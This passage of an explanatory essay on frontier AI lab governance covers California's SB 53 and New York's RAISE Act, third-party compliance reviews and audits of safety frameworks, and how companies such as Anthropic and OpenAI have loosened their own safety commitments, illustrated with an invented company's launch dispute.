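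The agreements also give outsiders with legal powers a reason to keep watching. Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated California's agreement, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack.

### What state law requires

California and New York both regulate the largest developers' safety practices. The table summarises the parts that affect an internal review body.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
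|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal governance | Publish a safety framework, including how the company makes sure staff follow it | Publish a similar framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Staff reports | Anonymous channel and protection from retaliation | General state labour law |
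| Outside audit | Not required, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither state prescribes who makes the final decision on a launch. A developer could publish a framework in which the chief executive decides everything alone and still comply.

SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. The attorney general can therefore enforce a promise that the company made voluntarily. If the invented company's framework required a reliable filter and the company launched without one, it could face a penalty even if nobody was harmed.

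This rule gives companies a reason to promise less. It also matters which document counts as the framework, because OpenAI has two. OpenAI describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer one was written for regulators, and its processes apply to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's rules about the advisory group and the chief executive are mostly in the older document, so it isn't certain that California could penalise the company for ignoring them.

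The penalties are also small for companies of this size. In the invented case, the $1 million fine is less than the sales lost in six hours of delay, so an executive who considered only the fine would launch. But a lawsuit also hurts the company in other ways, because lawyers can demand its records and customers read about the case.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 authors, argues that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One of its authors is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who became an Anthropic executive in August. Readers should know that someone at a regulated company helped write the report, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

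OpenAI's chief global affairs officer has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Unlike a voluntary promise, legislation would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

The federal government has so far chosen an agreement without legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of directors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding". An employee could cite the accord in a dispute with her manager but couldn't sue over a breach.

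### Checks by outsiders

An internal auditor can check whether staff followed a procedure, but she works for the company, and outsiders must rely on the company's account of what she found. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent firm check whether a developer follows its own framework. It describes three increasingly ambitious versions.

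| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and a firm that tests AI models | An accounting firm and specialists in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operations and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
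| Effect of a breach | No delay | Certain work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would have missed most of the known disputes. An organisation chart from 2022 would have shown the Deployment Safety Board, but not what it had approved.

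Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Telling an auditor would be a useful second way for an evaluator to raise a concern if their manager won't listen. But staff may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and confidential information can leak. One study they cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Homewood and colleagues think developers can limit the risk of leaks by restricting what each reviewer sees and tracking which files they open.

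A yearly review would be too slow to affect a five-day dispute. If breaches happen at random through the year, the average one would be six months old by the time of the review, and the company might already have replaced the model. The review's value lies in making the next launch more orderly. A compliance review also doesn't test whether the framework is good. OpenAI's chief executive could reject the advisory group's advice on every launch and the company would still pass the review, because the framework permits him to do so.

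In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions, and would have access to staff and confidential records. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The next level, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading developers, uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements.

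They say the top two audit levels aren't yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out a company deceiving it about something important. For now, audits are better at catching carelessness than determined deception, though false records are harder to maintain when an auditor can interview the people who wrote them.

Whoever pays the auditor may influence the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. They also want a public body to inspect the auditors, as the United States has for company accounts, with standards that the government approves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body by early 2027. Common standards would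 help auditors compare companies, but the three companies would have an interest in standards that they already meet.

### What if the company changes the rule?

A company can obey its own rules and still do what it likes if it can change them first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a well-known promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

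Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. The company also thought that tests of dangerous capabilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

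The argument about competitors has some force. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model two months later, a pause by Anthropic delays the danger to the public by about two months. But every company in the race can use the same reasoning and cite the others. It also lets a company drop its promise to pause when the promise would be most useful, since a company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, a clause that lets the company relax its requirements after a competitor releases a dangerous model.

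In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly. It could have kept the pledge and interpreted "adequate" ever more loosely, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice. It also promised regular Risk Reports. But nobody could enforce the pledge, including staff who had joined the company because of it.

State law does little to stop a developer from weakening its own safety framework. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can see that a rule is weaker, but the attorney general then enforces the new version. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are harder to change because the company isn't the only party to them.

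A company can make its rules harder to change by requiring the consent of directors or trustees whom the chief executive doesn't choose, and by delaying when changes take effect. Rules sometimes need to change, as OpenAI found when Astra reached a level for which the company had no finished standard. A delay would still allow such changes, and those that made the rules stricter could take effect at once.

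In the invented company, the chief executive could amend the framework on the evening of Monday's ruling to require the extra safeguards only when testing had proved a danger. The product team would then comply with the framework when it launched on Tuesday. If amendments that loosened the rules took effect only after 60 days and never applied to a model already under review, she would have to override the panel in her own name to launch on Tuesday.
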